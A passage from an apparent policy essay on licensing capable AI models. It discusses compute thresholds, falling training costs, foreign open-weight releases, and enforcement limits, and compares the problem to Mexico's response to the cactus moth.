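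The licence also has to cover the right models, which Salvador would identify before training by how much computation the developer plans to use. He estimated in 2024 that training a model with the abilities implied by his threshold cost more than $150 million, but would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A fixed computation limit would then miss capable models trained with less computation, while a lower limit would bring in far more companies than the regulator could inspect. The regulator could also use test results, but only for models it knows about.

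Foreign developers are a harder problem. If the United States refused a licence for open weights and a foreign company published a similar model, Americans could download the foreign one. The refusal would still have prevented one release and perhaps delayed the technology's spread, but it would also have put the American company at a disadvantage. Salvador lists the effect on America's lead in AI among the challenges that could defeat a licensing scheme.

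Mexico was in a similar position when the cactus moth reached Florida, but it could search its coast for moths and destroy the first few. A government cannot clear copied weights from private computers in the same way. It has more power over hosted systems because it can forbid local firms to buy a foreign service and order internet companies to block it, though determined users may get round the block. An agreement between the countries where the leading developers work would be more effective. It would need to cover fewer governments than an agreement on insects, as long as training the most capable models remains so expensive that only a few companies can afford it.
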